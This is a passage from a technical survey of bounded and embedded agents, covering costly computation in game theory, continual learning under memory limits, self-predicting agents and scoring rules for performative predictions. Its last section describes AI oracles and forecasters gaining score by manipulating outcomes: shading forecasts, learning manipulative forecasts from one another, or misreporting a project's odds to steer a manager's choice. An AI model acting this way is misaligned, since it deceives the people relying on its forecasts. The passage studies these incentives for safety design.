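### How much one agent should think

A single decision maker faces the same costs, and Halpern and Pass (2011) adapt the model to this case in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. One difficulty is that once you have seen the number in the bet, either a program that just prints "prime" or one that just prints "composite" will give the right answer very fast, but you don't know which. Standard probability theory cannot represent this doubt, just as it cannot represent doubt about the digit of π.

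Halpern and Pass therefore allow impossible states, such as one in which 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) or one in which a program stops sooner than it really does. The agent chooses the machine *M* with the highest value of

Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) · u(*s*, *t*, O(*M*, *s*, *t*), C(*M*, *s*, *t*)),

where *s* is a state, *t* is the agent's type, O is the machine's output in that state and C is its complexity. This gives the agent a way to act under logical uncertainty, one of the problems on Demski and Garrabrant's list, but it doesn't explain where the probabilities should come from.

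The model can assign value to information that ordinary decision theory treats as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning it is worth $1 million to you. The combination has 40 binary digits, and you have time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Someone offers you the first 20 digits. These digits don't change the probability that the secret is any particular number, so by the usual calculation they have no value. But they raise your chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty, and your expected gain from 95 cents to $1 million.

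Halpern and Pass value conversations in a similar way. If you earn 100 points for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100, you expect 1 point on your own. If you can ask someone who knows the number seven yes-or-no questions, you can always find it, so that conversation is worth 99 points. If the other person will reveal the number only after you factor the product of two huge primes, the conversation is worth almost nothing, because the factoring takes too much computation.

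Several well-known biases also look more reasonable once thinking carries a penalty. Suppose you win 1 point for guessing which of two equally likely claims is true. Each report you read is right 70% of the time, and reading it takes 0.1 points off your score. One report raises your chance of being right from 50% to 70%, which adds 0.2 points on average, so it is worth reading. A second could at most create a tie, so it wouldn't improve your guess. Three reports would raise your chance to 78.4%, but the extra two would add only 0.084 points on average and take off 0.2. Your best choice is to read one report and ignore the rest, which looks like giving too much weight to first impressions.

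People can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two jurors stop listening once one side is three reports ahead. The first juror starts with a lean towards innocence equivalent to one report, and the second starts neutral. If the first two reports favour innocence and the next five favour guilt, the first juror stops after two and decides on innocence, while the second hears all seven and decides on guilt.

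Instead of charging an agent for memory, a model can limit how much it has. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews both approaches and gives an example of how little memory an agent may need. The world is either good or bad and switches between the two with probability 0.001 per round. A risky action gains 1 point when the world is good and loses 1 when it is bad. A safe action earns no points and gives no information about the state of the world. After a risky action, the agent sees one of four signals, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the good state and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in the bad state.

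Their automaton moves up a state when it receives the most favourable signal, moves down a state when it receives the least favourable one, and ignores the other two. In the bottom state it plays safe but occasionally tries the risky action again. An agent that always knew the state of the world would average 0.5 points per round. The automaton averages more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with only two. Halpern and colleagues prove that automata of this type approach the best possible average as they get more states, if the world changes rarely enough. They add that a high enough charge for extra states has the same effect as a cap.

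### Changing programs partway through

Partway through a program's calculation, it may turn out that the rest is unnecessary, or that a different program would do better. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2019) study whether a player would want to switch programs during a run. They treat every step of the computation as a move in a larger game, and the machine's internal state as a description of what the player knows at that point. A player who chooses a machine with fewer states to use less memory therefore chooses to forget, whereas in the absent-minded driver's problem the rules fix what the driver forgets.

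In one example, a player has to choose between a small program and a large one before receiving one of two equally likely inputs. These are the payoffs after subtracting the 0.75 points that the larger program costs on either input:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Large program | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

Before the input is known, the small program is the better choice. But if the input turns out to be 0, the player would prefer the large one, because the loss on input 1 no longer matters.

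Halpern and Pass give two definitions of equilibrium for such cases. Under the *interim* definition, the player must never want to switch programs, so the small program fails. Under the *ex ante* definition, the player considers only switches that leave the cost of every other course of events unchanged. Switching to the large program would also raise the cost of input 1, so the player doesn't consider it, and the small program passes. The two definitions agree if the cost of a run depends only on what happens in that run, as running time does. They also agree if a player can switch only to programs with the same number of states. Halpern and Pass consider that restriction reasonable, because a player can change software in the middle of a calculation but can't acquire new hardware.

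If the players choose from finitely many machines and the game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has an *ex ante* equilibrium with the same outcomes. The *interim* results depend on when a player reconsiders. Suppose that at each step a human has a small chance of looking at the machine's state and deciding whether to replace the machine. Halpern and Pass report that a version of the absent-minded driver's problem then has a Nash equilibrium but no *interim* equilibrium.

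### Who pays for choosing the machine?

Finding the best machine is itself a computation. If that search lowers the player's payoff, the player needs to know how much searching is worthwhile, which takes another computation, and so on without end. Halpern and Pass acknowledge the problem. Their basic model assumes that choosing a machine doesn't lower a player's payoff and that players know how much using each machine would lower it.

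They argue that this suits players with enough experience of the available machines. The complexity function can also include a charge for finding a new machine, and different states can represent uncertainty about running times. But the player then needs a probability for statements such as "this program will stop within 10,000 steps", and working out that probability also takes computation.

Halpern and Pass were also exploring a model in which the player starts with a few machines that they understand. Running one of these machines counts as thinking, and may produce new machines or better estimates of the old ones. The player can stop thinking and act at any time. One can then ask whether the player is choosing well at each moment, given the machines they know about so far. This makes the problem more manageable, but the player still needs to have an estimate of what further thinking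 would achieve without computing it.

In a grant abstract reproduced on the website Grantome, the two researchers planned to extend the model to charge for computing beliefs and best responses. In their 2019 paper, they wrote that they still did not know how to charge for these computations or how the charges should affect the definition of equilibrium.

The regress is less serious from the external perspective. A designer can use a lot of computation to find a good program once and then run it millions of times, so the search adds little computation per decision. An agent that meets a new problem by itself doesn't have this advantage. The boundedly rational inductive agents of the previous section avoid the regress by testing hypotheses instead of calculating which is best, but they are only guaranteed to choose well in the limit.

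Another objection is that the theory doesn't explain much, because the modeller can justify any behaviour by picking a suitable cost function. Halpern and Pass point out that for any strategies a computer can carry out, some cost function makes those strategies the best choice whatever the other players do. The modeller only has to assign a high enough cost to everything else.

Halpern and Pass reply that people do stick with strategies they know are not optimal, because changing takes effort. Their own explanations also use simple charges, such as a charge for memory or for reading a report. Researchers can test some of these charges. For example, they could show the players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma how many rounds remain, much as counters show competitive swimmers how many laps are left. If this changes how people play, remembering the round number probably took effort.

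Such tests would answer the objection best if a cost measured in one game predicted behaviour in another. Halpern and Pass leave such experiments to future work. For software, designers can measure running time and memory directly, so they have much less room to invent a convenient cost function. They would still have to decide how many points to deduct for each second of running time.

### Players whose intentions leak

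In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) make another small change to game theory to deal with players who may detect each other's plans. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm *r*, and being sued costs it a larger amount *p*, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε.

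Suppose each firm expects the other not to sue unless it learns of a planned lawsuit, in which case it will sue too. Suing is then worth *r* − ε*p* on average, so neither firm sues if ε*p* is greater than *r*. If suing gains $1 million, being sued costs $20 million and the chance of a leak is 10%, a firm that decides to sue loses $1 million on average.

Program games also make cooperation possible by letting players respond to each other's plans, but everyone's program has to be public. Here a small chance that a plan leaks is enough. The players also don't have to commit to a response, since each needs only a belief about how the other would react.

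To define rationality for such players, let μ be a player's belief about what the others will do if she keeps her strategy σ. Let μ′ be her belief about what they would do if she switched to σ′. She is rational if

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ′) for every alternative σ′.

Ordinary game theory uses μ on both sides because it assumes that the other players' strategies stay the same when she switches. Under that assumption, defection is the only rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

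Halpern and Pass also work out which strategies players could choose if they may hold any belief about how others would react. They assume that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. These assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Removing such strategies may make others removable. Every strategy that survives this process is consistent with the assumptions.

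This rules out very little. With the payoffs from the first section, cooperating can earn as much as 3 and defecting as little as 1, so both survive. Every quality level also survives in the Traveler's Dilemma that Conitzer and Oesterheld use. To get a definite prediction, someone has to specify which beliefs about leaks and reactions are reasonable. For the two firms, records of how often plans leak and how rivals respond could help.

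They would not help with a program that plays against its copy. If the program believes the copy would switch whenever it did, it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates. The definition of rationality allows this belief but doesn't require it, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether the program should hold it.

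## Reinforcement learning theory: the agent is smaller than its world

Halpern and Pass let a player choose how much computation to use, given that computing lowers its utility. Reinforcement learning theorists more often treat a learner's size as fixed and ask how it should use the memory it has. Some have concluded that a small learner in a large enough world should never stop learning.

Older theory describes agents that finish learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses one of two coins to toss and earns a point for heads. It doesn't know the coins' biases, but the biases never change, so it gradually works out which coin is better. It then has nothing important left to learn, and its regret per toss falls to zero.

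*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) contrasts this with an agent that predicts electricity prices. Because the market keeps changing, engineers commonly train a new neural network from scratch every month or so, on perhaps the past year of data. This wastes the computation that went into the earlier networks and prevents the agent from developing skills that take longer than a year to learn. Continual learning, the study of agents that never finish learning, dates back to the 1990s and arose independently of the AI safety community.

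### Two rooms and one bit of memory

In a 2024 workshop paper, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, so an agent may be unable to store the best solution however long it learns. Such an agent should instead keep updating an approximate solution to suit its current situation, an approach known as tracking.

Tracking makes sense if the world changes. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued in 2007 that it can also help in a world that stays the same, and a small example shows why.

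A building has two rooms with two doors each. In each room, a prize is always behind the same door, which someone chose long ago by tossing a coin. An agent alternates between the rooms, spending 100 days in each before switching. Each day it picks a door and then sees where the prize was. It can see which room it is in, but it has only one bit of memory, and it would need two to store the right door for both rooms.

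The agent could use its bit to permanently store the right door for the first room. It would then find the prize every day in the first room and, on average, half the time in the second, or 75% of the time overall. It could instead store whichever door was right yesterday. On the first day after a move, that door comes from the other room and is right only half the time, but on the other 99 days it is always right, so the agent finds the prize 99.5% of the time.

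An agent with two bits would do slightly better and would soon have nothing left to learn. The agent with one bit has to keep relearning the same two facts, although the building never changes. Kumar and colleagues compare this to people who have to relearn how to fill in their tax forms every year.

Tracking works here because the agent stays in each room for a while. If each stay lasts *L* days, tracking finds the prize on a fraction 1 − 1/(2*L*) of the days, which is more than 75% only if *L* is greater than two. An agent that changed rooms every day would do better to learn one room permanently.

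It is debatable whether the tracking agent learns forever. Its stored bit keeps changing, but its rule, "store yesterday's door and pick it today", stays the same. David Abel and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by defining continual learning relative to a chosen set of policies. An agent learns continually if it never settles on one policy from the set. If the set contains only "always left" and "always right", and the prizes are on opposite sides in the two rooms, the tracking agent never settles on either, so it learns continually. If the set also contains the tracking rule, the agent settles on that rule from the first day and does not count as a continual learner.

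### Putting a limit on the agent

One way to make the hypothesis precise is to limit the agent directly. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) proved that a small learner can perform reasonably well in a world of any size. Their agent uses a fixed rule to compress everything that has happened into one of *S* states and learns the value of each action in each state.

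In their example, the agent runs a service station with room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service costs nothing but has only a 50% chance of finishing at each step, while fast service costs 50 cents and always finishes in one step. The station's reputation depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, and a bad reputation keeps new customers away. The agent remembers only whether a customer is present.

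The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns 50 cents per step. An agent that measures how often customers arrive and assumes this rate won't change never tries fast service. An agent that tries it occasionally doesn't adopt it either, presumably because one slow service among the last twelve is enough to spoil the reputation. Dong and colleagues' agent eventually learns that fast service attracts customers, although it can't store even one of the last twelve service times.

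Their general result limits the agent's regret. Let *A* be the number of actions and *T* the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy has averaging time τ if its expected average reward over *n* steps, from any starting point, is always within τ/*n* of its long-run average. Compared with any policy whose averaging time is at most τ, the agent's total regret is at most about

(√(*SA*) + τ) · *T*^(4/5) + *SA* · *T*^(1/5) + τ⁵ + Δ · *T*,

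leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last term contains the distortion, Δ. Two different histories can put the agent in the same state even though an action is worth more after one than after the other. Δ is the largest such difference over planning horizons of τ or more.

This formula doesn't include the number of states in the world. Many earlier bounds grew with that number, so they gave no useful guarantee in an environment like the World Wide Web. Learning can still be slow, because the first term, per step, shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/5). Making it ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many steps.

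The last term's per-step contribution doesn't shrink over time, because it comes from what the agent's states leave out. If the best policy based on those states has a finite averaging time, the agent eventually loses at most 4Δ per step compared with the best policy of any kind. In some environments, every policy based on the same states loses at least Δ per step.

This kind of regret avoids part of Oesterheld's objection. Dong and colleagues compare what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following another policy from the start, so the comparison includes the customers that fast service would have attracted. But the environment in their model responds only to the agent's actions so far. It can't read the agent's program, as a predictor in Newcomb's problem might.

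Dong and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the compression rule in advance is a limitation, since it means the agent can't learn what to remember. Kumar and colleagues let the designer choose the rule and limit only how much the agent stores. The aim is to maximise the long-run average reward under the condition

H(*Uₜ*) ≤ *C*,

where *Uₜ* is everything the agent has stored at time *t*, and H is its entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to write it down. The underlying limit is on computation per step, which in practice restricts how much information an agent can keep and use.

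Kumar and colleagues prove that storing *H* bits can improve an agent's predictions by at most *H* bits, compared with an uninformed guess. How close the agent gets to this limit depends on what it stores. In the two rooms, an uninformed guess leaves one bit of uncertainty about the right door each day. Permanently storing the first room removes half a bit on average, while storing yesterday's door removes about 0.95 bits.

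The limit also means that regret may never vanish. In another of their examples, an agent predicts a stream of bits, in which each bit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose the probability is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. An agent with plenty of memory learns which it is, and is then right 90% or 80% of the time, or 85% on average. An agent that needs its only bit of memory to store the latest bit can't collect evidence about the probability. If it always predicts a change, it is right 55% of the time on average, no matter how long it runs.

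Machine learning researchers often call a network's loss of an old skill "catastrophic forgetting." Kumar and colleagues argue that forgetting does no harm if the information won't be useful again, or if the agent can relearn it quickly. They divide a limited agent's errors into forgetting, which is losing stored information that would have helped later, and implasticity, which is failing to store new information that would have helped. In the two rooms, the tracking agent loses prizes only through forgetting, and the agent with the permanent record loses them only through implasticity.

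An agent with less memory doesn't always need to learn differently. Kumar and colleagues analysed an agent that tracks a drifting number through noisy measurements and found that the best learning rate did not depend on the agent's capacity.

Common tests of continual learning don't capture the difficulty of a big world. In one, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and every so often the experimenters scramble the pixels in a new way. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) object that such abrupt changes are unnatural and would surprise even an agent with unlimited memory. They also note that once the network is large enough, making it larger soon helps little.

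They propose two requirements for a better test. The first is that the lowest possible error should fall in proportion to 1/*c*ᵏ as the capacity *c* grows, for some fixed *k*. If *k* is 1, for example, ten times the capacity cuts that error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. The second is that the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

Their candidate is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Despite its simplicity, Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The agent sees part of the row and predicts what will appear there next. When the researchers measured capacity by the depth of a neural network, the error fell in roughly the way needed to meet the first requirement.

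### An agent made of the world's own cells

Alex Lewandowski, who co-wrote that paper, has since argued against imposing limits by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary, and that a cap on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. Explicit limits also restrict the benefits of making agents bigger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. Lewandowski and colleagues want the limit to follow from the agent's place in the world, and they cite *Embedded Agency* for the point that formal models usually leave out the fact that agents are part of their environment.

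Their example of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Patterns in this grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of cells could run a learning algorithm. Some of its cells would hold the agent's input, some its output and the rest its internal state, and the game's rule would do all the agent's computing. Lewandowski and colleagues use the game to show that worlds of the kind they need exist, not to suggest that anyone should build an agent this way.

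They call such a world a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can simulate any algorithm, and local because every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, and its state after two steps depends on the cell and the 24 cells around it.

The main equivalence theorem applies if, over some number of steps, the agent's input cells are the only outside cells that affect its internal state. The agent is then equivalent to an ordinary policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an environment whose state the agent can see only in part. The POMDP has infinitely many states and the agent has finitely many, so the world is always bigger than the agent. For example, an agent with ten two-coloured internal cells has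 only 1,024 internal configurations, so if it keeps receiving the same input, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps.

Because the agent is made of cells, it also has a minimum size, and one step of its computation may take many steps of the grid. So it generally can't observe the world in full detail or keep up with every change.

The theorem is useful for reinforcement learning because theorists can keep using a familiar model. But it also gives the agent much of the separation from its world that Alexei has from his video game. The agent's input cells shield its internal state from the rest of the grid, so the theorem doesn't cover a neighbouring pattern that alters that state directly. In this setting, Emmy's main remaining problem is that she is smaller than her world.

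### A goal that rewards learning

Lewandowski and colleagues also give their agent a new goal, which they call interactivity. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and let K(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. An agent's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity over the next *T* steps is

K(next *T* steps of behaviour) − K(next *T* steps of behaviour | past behaviour).

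An agent that does the same thing forever has almost no interactivity, because both terms are small. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has almost none, because both terms are large and knowing the past doesn't help predict what it will do. High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows in proportion to its capacity.

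They propose, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. A simple counterexample is a machine that outputs a random string of 1,000 bits in a loop. A program that prints the string from scratch needs about 1,000 bits, while a program with access to the past output needs only a short instruction to copy it. The machine's interactivity is therefore about 1,000 bits, although it never learns anything.

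No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments use a substitute based on prediction errors. A predictor forecasts the agent's behaviour. One copy of the predictor stops learning now, and another continues to learn over the next few steps. The approximate interactivity is

Σ [(error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)²].

This version handles the looping machine better. Once the predictor has learned the loop, both copies predict it equally well and the interactivity is zero.

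Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning, which largely matches the two requirements for a big world. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are the same and the interactivity is zero. If the agent's policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn what the agent does, and the difference disappears.

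The second part of this result depends more on the agent's goal than on the size of its world. An agent rewarded for learning has to keep learning wherever it is. The agent in the two rooms was rewarded only for prizes, and it had to keep learning because it couldn't remember both doors. Its situation is closer to the one Javed and Sutton's hypothesis addresses.

### Linear and nonlinear networks

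The experiments use an agent with no outside world. Its only input is its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, from which it produces the next action. The policy is a neural network with at most four layers, and the predictor is always linear.

At each step, the program works out the agent's next ten actions and calculates the errors of the frozen and learning predictors on them. It adjusts the policy once to increase the difference between the two errors, takes one action and updates the real predictor. The policy therefore has to find actions that the predictor can't yet forecast but can quickly learn to forecast.

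Lewandowski and colleagues compared policies that used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative numbers with zero, with policies that used only linear layers. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions formed a shifting wave that a linear predictor could follow briefly but had to keep relearning. Widening the linear networks helped slightly. Deepening them helped much more, although their interactivity also fluctuated more.

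The benefit of depth is surprising, because a stack of linear layers can compute only linear functions, which a single layer can compute too. Lewandowski and colleagues think extra layers let the network change its function faster. If so, "capacity" here means something different from the memory in their theorems.

The failure of the ReLU networks is also hard to interpret. Training works backwards through ten steps of up to four layers each, which is like training a network up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that training instability could partly explain the difference. A linear predictor may also have favoured linear policies. The experiment is a reason to test nonlinear networks further, but it doesn't establish that they are worse at adapting in general.

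### Are explicit limits a mistake?

A defender of explicit limits could reply that somebody still has to choose an embedded agent's limit, because its capacity depends on how many cells hold its internal state. Embedding explains why every agent has some limit, but it doesn't determine how large that limit should be.

An explicit limit does not have to discourage larger agents either. A designer can raise *C* when better hardware becomes available. The 2024 paper even requires that a good test reward every increase in capacity, and Lewandowski and colleagues adopt its requirements.

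Explicit limits also connect the subject to older theory. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) studies agents that can retain only a limited amount of information about the past. When that limit is removed, the paper's formulation includes Kalman filtering, the classic method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Researchers can use this connection to study what changes as memory shrinks.

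The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that large networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to store information from their data, so counting parameters doesn't measure H(*Uₜ*). An experimenter can limit the number of parameters or operations instead, but the theorems about information then apply only indirectly. Interactivity is also hard to measure, since its exact form is uncomputable and the substitute depends on the choice of predictor.

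### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and coauthors, studies settings with several learners. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment follows stable rules and that an agent's policy is separate from the environment. Other learners break the first assumption because their behaviour changes as they learn, so an agent has to predict how they will change.

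The proposed agents use Bayesian reasoning to predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is about the rest of the world. If another agent runs a similar algorithm, what the first agent learns about itself is also evidence about the other.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, if an agent is confident that a near-copy will match its move and uses that belief to evaluate its options, it cooperates for the same reason an EDT agent does. Meulemans and coauthors show that self-prediction leads to forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve, and they develop new game-theoretic solution concepts for these forms of cooperation.

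They also extend AIXI, which couldn't consider any environment that contained AIXI itself. Their idealised agents start with a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones. These agents can make consistent predictions about one another, including about one another's predictions, and so on without end.

Meulemans and coauthors suggest that this could serve as a gold standard for learning among several embedded agents. No real agent could meet it exactly, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. A learner with limited memory would need a rough model of itself and of the other agent, and the idealised result doesn't show how much of the cooperation would remain under that approximation.

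## Paying for predictions that change what they predict

Agents like those of Meulemans and coauthors have to work out how their own behaviour affects what they predict. A designer could leave that reasoning to the agent and instead change its reward, so that it gains nothing by influencing what it predicts. The reward is money for a human expert and, for an AI system, the score that developers train it to maximise.

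Safety researchers came to this problem through oracle AI, the proposal to make a powerful system safer by limiting it to answering questions. Its answers can still do harm. If investors trust an oracle that predicts a rise in share prices, they may buy shares and make the prediction come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

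*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs meant to give helpful answers without manipulating anyone. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it, and a low-bandwidth oracle can pass on only a limited amount of information. *Contest*, a forum post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, explains that the counterfactual oracle's reward depends on its answer only when no human sees it, and that the low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers.

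These restrictions make the oracles less useful. If a newspaper asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a bank run is, the oracle estimates the chance in a world where the newspaper publishes nothing. The chance may be quite different once savers have read the forecast. The design can also fail if several people use it. Suppose two newspapers hide their oracles' answers on different days. Each oracle then earns rewards on days when savers are reading the other's forecast, so the oracles may learn manipulative forecasts from each other.

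### What the Brier loss rewards

Bob's payment in the card game from the first section is the Brier loss, the best-known proper scoring rule. If a forecaster reports *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

On the right, (*p* − *q*)² measures the forecaster's error and *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't influence the event can reduce only the error, so honesty is best. One who can influence it can also reduce the loss by pushing *q* away from one half.

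Predictions that change the probability of what they predict are known as performative. Suppose people fill their tanks when they hear that a petrol shortage is likely, so that a published forecast of *p* makes the probability of a shortage

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.3*p*.

An honest forecast must be a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people have read it. Here the fixed point is 0.3/0.7, or about 42.9%. But the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.3*p* + 0.4*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.375. The probability of a shortage is then 41.25%, so the forecaster understates it by 3.75 percentage points. This reduces the expected loss only from 0.2449 to 0.2438, but a forecaster that maximises its score will still choose the lower forecast.

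The size of the error follows a simple formula. Let *f*′(*p*) be the slope of *f*, which is how much the true probability changes per unit of change in the report. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) · (*p* − ½).

In the shortage example, this is 0.3 × (−0.125) = −0.0375. The error disappears only if the forecast is exactly 50% or a small change in it would have no effect.

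Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. They also prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

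Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of an event when the forecaster reports *p*. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster minimizes expected Brier loss, the report differs from *f*(*p*) by at most half the steepest slope of *f*. A slope of 0.1 therefore limits the error to five percentage points. The error can be larger when the forecast has more influence. If *f*(*p*) = 0.24 + 0.5*p*, the honest forecast is 48%, but the forecaster does best by reporting 0%, even though the event then has a 24% chance of happening.

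Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using a random matrix each time to determine the forecast's influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the reported and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the error from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. A quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. However, many real forecasts have far less influence than the simulated ones, where a change in the forecast could typically change the true probabilities by more than half as much.

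### A rule for two outcomes

For events that either happen or don't, a principal (the person who wants the forecast and pays for it) can make the error as small as desired. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the slope of *f*. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential scoring rule, which can be written with a constant *K* as:

- score if the event happens: e^(*Kp*) · (1/*K* + 1 − *p*)
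- score if it doesn't: e^(*Kp*) · (1/*K* − *p*)

An honest report earns the most on average if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the best report (again, unless it is 0 or 1) satisfies *p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)/*K*, so a large *K* makes the error small. If *K* is 30 in the shortage example, the forecaster reports 44.3% and the true probability is 43.3%.

The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. With *K* at 30, a small mistake about an event with a 75% chance lowers the forecaster's score by over three million times as much as the same mistake about an event with a 25% chance. An AI system trained on such scores might learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same drawback. For a given limit on the slope, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

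The exponential rule also gives the forecaster a preference between fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's forecast *p* makes the probability of a bank run

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all self-fulfilling. An honest forecast of either 10% or 90% has an average Brier loss of 0.09, so the Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a healthy bank to a failing one. The exponential rule pays more for higher honest forecasts, so the forecaster would choose 90% and make a run likely. The principal could reverse this by asking for the probability that there is no run, but would need to know beforehand which outcome is worse.

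With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When there are only two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down, and the exponential rule penalizes errors either way heavily compared with the gains from influence. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and no rule can do this in every direction across the whole triangle. When influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the limit on the slope.

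### Training that ignores influence

Developers may do better to train the forecaster after each forecast to match the probability that resulted, as if that probability were fixed, rather than have it maximise its expected score. If the first forecast of a petrol shortage is 50%, the true probability becomes 45%. A forecast of 45% makes it 43.5%, and a forecast of 43.5% makes it about 43.1%. The forecasts approach the honest forecast of 42.9%, and the forecaster is never rewarded for its influence.

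Oesterheld and colleagues show that learners with low regret also end up making accurate forecasts. Regret is measured as if the environment were fixed. Oesterheld considers this a flaw when agents choose between boxes, but it is an advantage in forecasting. Prediction markets, in which traders bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, also settle close to a fixed point if each trader is a small part of the market.

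These methods work for any number of outcomes, but they don't choose between good and bad fixed points. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 50% fall towards 10%, while forecasts that start at 65% rise towards 90%. The bank may fail because of where the forecasts started, even though nobody is trying to cause a run.

### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds the threat of an audit. The event has an initial probability *p*, and a report *r* changes it to α*r* + (1 − α)*p*. The petrol shortage fits this model if α is 0.3 and *p* is 3/7. An audit is more likely to catch the expert the further the report is from *p*. If the expected fine is *c*(*r* − *p*)² on top of the Brier loss, the best report (as long as it lies between 0 and 1 and the fine is not too small) is

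*r* = *p* + α(2*p* − 1)/(2*c* + 2 − 4α).

With no fine, this gives the same 37.5% as before. With *c* = 1 the expert reports 41.3%, and with *c* = 10 about 42.7%. As *c* grows, the report approaches the honest 42.9% but never reaches it, and Chan proves that the same is true of any strictly proper rule unless *p* is 0, ½ or 1.

Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy. If the expert can then lose money only through an audit, the best report is exactly *p*. This is practical only if the auditor can tell how far the report was from *p*, and an auditor who knows that much may not need the expert. Chan also acknowledges that it's unclear how to fine an algorithm.

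The salary also rewards honesty about *p*, the probability before the forecast, rather than the probability after people read it. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts make events less certain, as when a favourite's supporters don't bother to vote. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning, a forecast of 90% reduces that chance to about 64%. The salary and audit still encourage the expert to report 90%, although the forecast that would be correct after people read it is about 78%.

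### Advice that decides what happens

Forecasts often change events because people act on them. A manager choosing between two projects could ask an expert how likely each is to succeed if chosen. These forecasts can't affect either project's chance of success, but they can affect which project the manager chooses.

Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The manager rewards the expert with 1 point minus twice the Brier loss, a form of the quadratic score, on the forecast for the chosen project. An honest expert expects 1 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52 points if the manager chooses A and 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.82 points if the manager chooses B. B's outcome is easier to predict because B is very likely to fail. The expert therefore does better by claiming that A has only a 5% chance, which leads the manager to choose B and leaves the false forecast for A untested.

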